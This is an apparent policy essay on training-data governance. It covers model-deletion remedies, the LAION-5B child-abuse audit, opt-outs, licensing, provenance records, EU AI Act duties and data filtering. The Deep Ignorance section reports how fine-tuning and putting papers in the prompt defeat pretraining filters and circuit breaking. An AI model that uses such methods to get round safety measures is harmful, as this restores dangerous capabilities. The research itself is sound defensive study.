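American copyright law also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. Whether a model's weights are a copy therefore affects whether a filter is enough, and could also determine whether a court has a basis for ordering the model's destruction. German law allows authors to demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless this would be disproportionate, and courts must also consider the legitimate interests of third parties. In the Suno case, GEMA asked for injunctions, information and damages rather than destruction.

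The remedy should depend partly on how much of the model relies on the wrongful data. Everalbum's facial recognition business depended heavily on photographs that users hadn't agreed to provide for that purpose, so letting it keep the models would have left it with much of what it had gained. By contrast, suppose a hospital trained a diagnostic model on scans from 100,000 patients and later found that 200 of them had never consented. Destroying the model for good would take a useful tool away from doctors and from patients who had agreed to help build it. If retraining cost tens of thousands of dollars, a court or regulator could reasonably tell the hospital to retrain without the 200 scans, and to stop using the old model in the meantime if that model exposed private information.

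The same order would be harder to defend for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. One patient's record contributes almost nothing to such a model, and a filter might protect the patient well enough while the developer prepares a replacement. Deletion also achieves less if the developer has already published the weights.

Cost can't be the only test of whether a model must be deleted, because a developer could then protect a model by making it bigger and mixing the wrongful data with more lawful data. A court that lets the developer keep an expensive model could instead order it to pay enough to remove the advantage it gained from the wrongful data. The court could also require the developer to leave that data out of its next model, which costs much less than repeating an old training run because the developer has to train the new model anyway.

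Deleting a model is easier to justify when it continues to cause serious harm and the developer can't show that a milder repair works. A court could set a deadline for removing the data, have an independent expert test the result and order the model's deletion if it fails the test. The court should order a company to take its model offline until the problem is fixed if the model reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, but that order would probably be excessive if the model sometimes quotes two lines of a song.

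## Controls before training: permission, records and data filtering

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train popular image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset, and anyone could download the model's weights. LAION could still correct the dataset, but not the models already trained on it.

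### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It collected the addresses of images and the descriptions that came with them, and discarded pairs in which the description didn't seem to match the image. The dataset contained more than 5 billion links with descriptions but no images, so each developer had to download the images separately.

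Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several ways of finding abuse images without looking at them. He explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. LAION had scored each image for how likely it was to be explicit. Thiel's team sent the addresses of high-scoring images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
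2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images, checked the matches.
3. The team searched the dataset for images whose content resembled the confirmed ones, and ran hundreds of thousands of these through PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, picked out likely abuse images that PhotoDNA didn't know, and the Canadian centre checked these too.
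5. The team compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked but may have worked when developers downloaded the images. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times what he had found.

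LAION had tried to filter out illegal images with keywords such as "underaged", a word that people who post abuse images are unlikely to use. In 2021 one of its engineers wrote that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child safety organisation while building the dataset.

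LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it used 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child protection organisations, along with Thiel's, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this an upper bound because many of them were probably dead, but the bound covers only images these organisations already knew. LAION also compared exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone crops or re-saves a picture. As a further precaution, it removed about 65 million pairs that combined a very high score for explicit content with suspicious keywords, which left 5.5 billion pairs.

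Publishing the correction was risky because a list of the deleted links would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed millions of harmless links at the same time. Anyone with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

The models were harder to deal with. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he wanted platforms to stop offering versions without safeguards (Fortune, 2023). The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the audit, but people who had already downloaded it still had it. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

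Unlearning the abuse images wouldn't necessarily have stopped a model from producing new ones. Thiel writes that the images probably influenced the models, but that a model can also combine what it has learned about children and about sexual activity. A model retrained without the 3,226 images could therefore still generate abuse images. To prevent that, a developer might have to leave out all explicit pictures, or all pictures of children. An output filter could block the generated images in a hosted product, but not when someone runs a copy of the weights on their own computer.

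The people in the pictures also have a claim that doesn't depend on what the model generates. In August 2026 a survivor sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its Grok model on images of her abuse and that Grok had generated new ones of her. She is seeking damages and an injunction against further harm, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. xAI did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment. If the allegations are true, replacing Grok with a model trained without the images would end one source of new pictures. But xAI would still have acquired and copied a record of her abuse, and it would still owe her compensation for that and for the pictures Grok had already made.

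### Asking permission

The earliest control is deciding which data to collect. A developer needs each owner's consent under an opt-in system, but under an opt-out system it may use any data it can lawfully access unless the owner objects. The EU's exception for text and data mining is opt-out for commercial developers, who must respect objections made in a machine-readable form.

The most common opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. A newspaper can use it to turn away OpenAI's crawler while admitting Google's search crawler. But the file is only a request, and it applies to a website rather than to a person or a work. Someone whose phone number appears on a stranger's site can't edit that site's robots.txt, and a novelist can't edit a pirate library's. Changing the file also doesn't remove pages that crawlers have already collected.

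Website owners have used robots.txt more as AI companies have collected more data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that within about a year, owners had closed off more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to 13% in mid-2025. TollBit profits from concern about this, which gives it a reason to overstate the problem, but its figures could also be too low because crawlers that pretend to be ordinary browsers are hard to count.

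It is also unclear what counts as an objection that software can read. A photographer sued LAION for downloading his picture from an agency whose website prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the Hamburg court's 2024 finding that the download was a reproduction, but LAION won because it had made the copy for scientific research. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and held that software couldn't have read such a prohibition in 2021, when LAION made the copy. A language model could easily read one now, so the answer may be different for newer datasets.

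In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers don't respect the tools that exist. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry could list works instead of websites, which would help the novelist. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry group's blog, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against requiring ineffective opt-out tools and prefers international standards.

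In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt or with tests that separate people from bots, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The Board also suggests avoiding sites meant for children and using synthetic data where possible. It took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

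*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends opt-outs as a compromise. Biga argues that easier access to data always takes something away from its owners, and that copyright still protects them against infringing outputs. That protection doesn't help an author whose book improves a model that never quotes it. Biga does agree with Creative Commons that opt-outs need a standard, machine-readable form.

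If the EU's highest court adopts Advocate General Szpunar's view of training, objecting will be authors' main way to keep lawfully accessible works out of commercial models. The court may leave the question open in Like Company, but two other Hungarian cases about generative AI and copyright are also pending there, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

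### Licences and the cost of consent

Asking every owner for permission would be expensive. At one cent per document, finding and asking the owners of K2-V2's 40 billion distinct documents would cost $400 million, before any payments to them. Many documents share an owner, which would reduce the total, but tracing someone who posted on a forum under a nickname fifteen years ago would probably cost much more than one cent.

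Collective licences make getting permission cheaper, because a developer can negotiate one contract with an organisation that represents thousands of authors or composers instead of dealing with each of them. The organisation collects the fee and divides it among its members, who have to trust it to set a fair price and to let them refuse. The Swedish music society STIM started offering such a licence to AI music companies in September 2025. *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether Nordic organisations' AI licences comply with the EU directive on collective rights management. A collective licence can't cover rights that the members don't hold. For example, a photographers' society can't consent on behalf of the people in the photographs.

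Another option is to train only on text that is already free to use. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, research papers and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on a similar amount of less carefully licensed text.

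The result refutes the claim that nobody can build a useful language model without unlicensed books and web pages, but it doesn't show that such a model can compete with the best ones. The Llama models date from 2023, and newer models of about the same size were trained on far more data and scored higher. Qwen3 8B, for instance, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The Swiss project Apertus worked on a larger scale, releasing models in September 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used scraped pages without requiring an open licence, but they applied website owners' recent opt-outs, even to pages collected years earlier. The models performed well compared with others whose training data are public, but not compared with the leading commercial models. Respecting opt-outs therefore seems to exclude much less data than requiring an open licence,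 but most of the people whose pages remained had simply never objected.

Even an open licence isn't quite the same as consent to training. Someone who put holiday photographs online under a Creative Commons licence in 2010 agreed to copying, but almost certainly didn't foresee image generators. People also attach open licences to things they don't own, so a developer has to check who granted the licence as well as its terms.

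### Terms for data workers

When a developer pays people to write or label data, it can set fair terms in the contract. The disputes over Sama's work in Kenya suggest that these should include a minimum wage after tax, a limit on the number of distressing passages per shift, counselling that the contractor doesn't control, and the right to refuse a task without losing pay. The developer should also check payslips, because it can't tell much about what workers receive from the price it pays the contractor.

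The contract should also make the developer pay if the contractor can't. None of this is technically difficult, and the extra wages would add little to the cost of a large model. But an employer has to provide counselling and rest while people are doing the work, because compensation years later is a poor substitute.

Screening tools can also reduce how often people have to look at disturbing images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers didn't view any abuse images, because they could compare fingerprints with those of pictures that specialists had already examined. Someone still had to look at each picture once, but with a shared list of fingerprints, other developers don't have to hire people to look at it again.

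### Keeping records

Developers should start a provenance record when the data arrive. For each item, the record should show the source, the date, the licence or opt-out status on that date, and a fingerprint of the content. Later entries should show which filters the item passed and which models trained on it. For labels, the record should also show who made them and on what terms. If Susan complains three years later, the developer can look up her page and tell her which models trained on it.

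Amazon's experience shows why records of where data came from matter. In 2025 it scanned its AI training data for child sexual abuse images, deleted what it found before training, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC. That was better than discovering the images after training, as happened with LAION-5B. But the reports didn't include the images' sources, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because it couldn't use them to get the images taken down or help the police find the offenders.

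Amazon said it had obtained the data from outside sources and didn't have the details. Other companies made only a handful of reports, but these contained enough information for NCMEC to pass on to the police. Without that information, Amazon's screening did little to help the children in the pictures, though it protected the model. Amazon's reports were all of matches with images of real victims in a database of known abuse material, according to Stanford CIS, although Amazon says it set its scanner to accept many false matches.

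*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) suggests making record-keeping a legal duty. Large developers and data vendors would have to disclose their datasets to an independent evaluator, and vendors would have to verify who was buying certain kinds of data. Data owners could also plant unique strings, known as "canary tokens", in their text to detect unauthorised training.

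Data are difficult to control. A government can find the data centre that a developer needs to train a large model, but someone can copy a dataset onto a hard drive without the owner noticing, because the original remains where it was. A developer can also generate synthetic data in private. An honest developer's records are very useful for repairing its own mistakes, but an inspector who suspects a developer of dishonesty needs other evidence too.

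### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include recognising and respecting opt-outs. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025.

Developers use the template to list the main public datasets, describe licensed and synthetic data, and name the websites they scraped most heavily, usually the top 10% by amount of content taken. A newspaper can therefore learn that a developer scraped its site, but Susan probably can't learn anything about her page, because the summary lists websites, not individual documents.

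| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission could start enforcing them |
| 24 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | The deadline for models released before August 2025 |

Breaking these rules can cost a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also demand documents, examine a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement"), reports that companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about that model's copyright policy.

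Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the procedure for imposing fines was still in draft in October. Under the draft, the office would have five years to act on a violation, and certain steps in an investigation would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

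*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is still unclear how strictly the Commission will judge training-data summaries and copyright policies. An accurate but vague summary would give injured people little to act on, so it matters a lot whether the Commission's AI Office asks to see the records behind it.

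### Screening for illegal and private material

After collecting data, a developer can check for material that nobody should train on. For known abuse images, fingerprints work much better than a classifier because the images are so rare. The 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B were about one in 5.8 million. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless images would flag about 580,000 harmless images. LAION's additional filter removed about 29,000 pairs for every link identified by fingerprint.

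That may be acceptable for an image dataset with billions of other pictures. But new abuse images have no known fingerprint, so a developer also needs a classifier, which will still miss some. LAION concluded that the best available filters weren't reliable enough without lists from child protection organisations.

Private information is harder to define. A simple program can find strings that look like "555-123-4567" and replace them with a placeholder, though it will also replace some product codes. It can't recognise that a post about "my sister's new treatment" reveals somebody's illness, or distinguish a politician's public statement about their health from a patient's disclosure in a support group. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that might expose children's private information. LAION confirmed only some of them, but removed every link that it found in the dataset.

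Filtering a scraped dataset also doesn't make the scraping consensual. If a filter deletes a patient's forum post an hour after the crawler copied it, that limits the harm and keeps the post out of the model. But less sensitive posts by the forum's other members stay in the dataset without their permission.

### Filtering out a subject

A developer may also want to leave out lawful, public material because of what a model could do with it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered versions.

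Their filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. A program searches every document for these terms, which takes very little computation, and accepts those with fewer than two, about 91.6% of the main dataset. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents scores how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. This stage might remove a virology paper but should keep a newspaper article that mentions two pathogens.

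The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the second-stage classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches. This removed 8.4% of the main dataset. It also removed 9.4% of the documents for a final training phase, compared with 5% when the classifier was used.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $160,000, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Finding the same documents only after training would mean paying for that run again.

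The filtered models did no worse on subjects other than biology. When tested on dangerous biology without a list of possible answers, they did about as well as guessing. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens from the biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

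The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which, like the unlearning method RMU, changes a model's activations when the model processes dangerous text. The table summarises how the two approaches performed.

| What an attacker or ordinary user did | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model further on dangerous biology | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
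| Trained the model further on Wikipedia articles | Held | Soon failed |
| Put a paper containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Trained the model further and put the paper in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The second row matters most for companies that train published models further for their own work, since they could remove circuit breaking by accident. Filtering doesn't have this problem because there is no hidden knowledge for the new training to uncover.

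The third row shows the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still read a paper and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a layperson but easy with the right abstract. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one when the abstract was in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore find the knowledge its developer had left out. This ability to use supplied papers can be useful in a hosted product, because the developer could give trusted scientists access to a database of such papers and keep it from everyone else. Adding circuit breaking helped when a user supplied only the answer, but no combination withstood both attacks together.

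O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think good training material is a bigger obstacle than computation, since the WMDP researchers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien's team used small models that were weaker than others of the same size, and tested knowledge mainly with exam questions. It is still unknown whether filtering works as well in a frontier model, which might infer missing facts from related ones.

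Adding false biology to the training data as a further step did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false texts may have made the models better at guessing answers from the wording of biology questions.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, but can become rude or willing to help with crime without relying on any particular document. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise and counter it.

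### What filters remove by mistake

Filters can make a gap in the data worse. The makers of C4 discarded every web page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that this filter had discarded 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic English, compared with 6% of those in White American English. It was also especially likely to discard pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, though many of these pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

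If a collection had 1,000 documents in African American English and 1,000 in White American English, this filter would keep 580 of the first group and about 940 of the second. Nobody intended to remove a dialect, but the filter made African American English, which was already scarce on the web, even scarcer.

Filters have improved since then. The two-stage design lets a second model keep pages that a word list would have discarded. But a classifier can be biased too, especially if the people who labelled its examples considered a dialect rude. Before training, a developer can check for this by measuring what share of each dialect and language the filter removes. The developer should also read a sample of the discarded pages, because general tests of the finished model are unlikely to show that anything is missing.

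### Models that are already public

Better rules for new datasets don't change the models that people have already downloaded. The EU requires providers of older models to publish training-data summaries by August 2027, but publishing a summary doesn't change a model's weights. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as 高 reported. The ban applies regardless of a model's training data, so it can be enforced against companies that still offer an unsafe old model, but it is much harder to enforce against someone who runs a copy at home.

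Output from old models can also contaminate new datasets. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that the suit against xAI alleges the company used images generated by Grok as further training data. A newly generated abuse image doesn't match any fingerprint on the lists of known images. If someone posts it online, a crawler can collect it, and a developer that checks only for known images will train on it. Developers therefore need classifiers and records of synthetic data even if they have never used LAION-5B, and child protection organisations have to keep adding new images to their lists.
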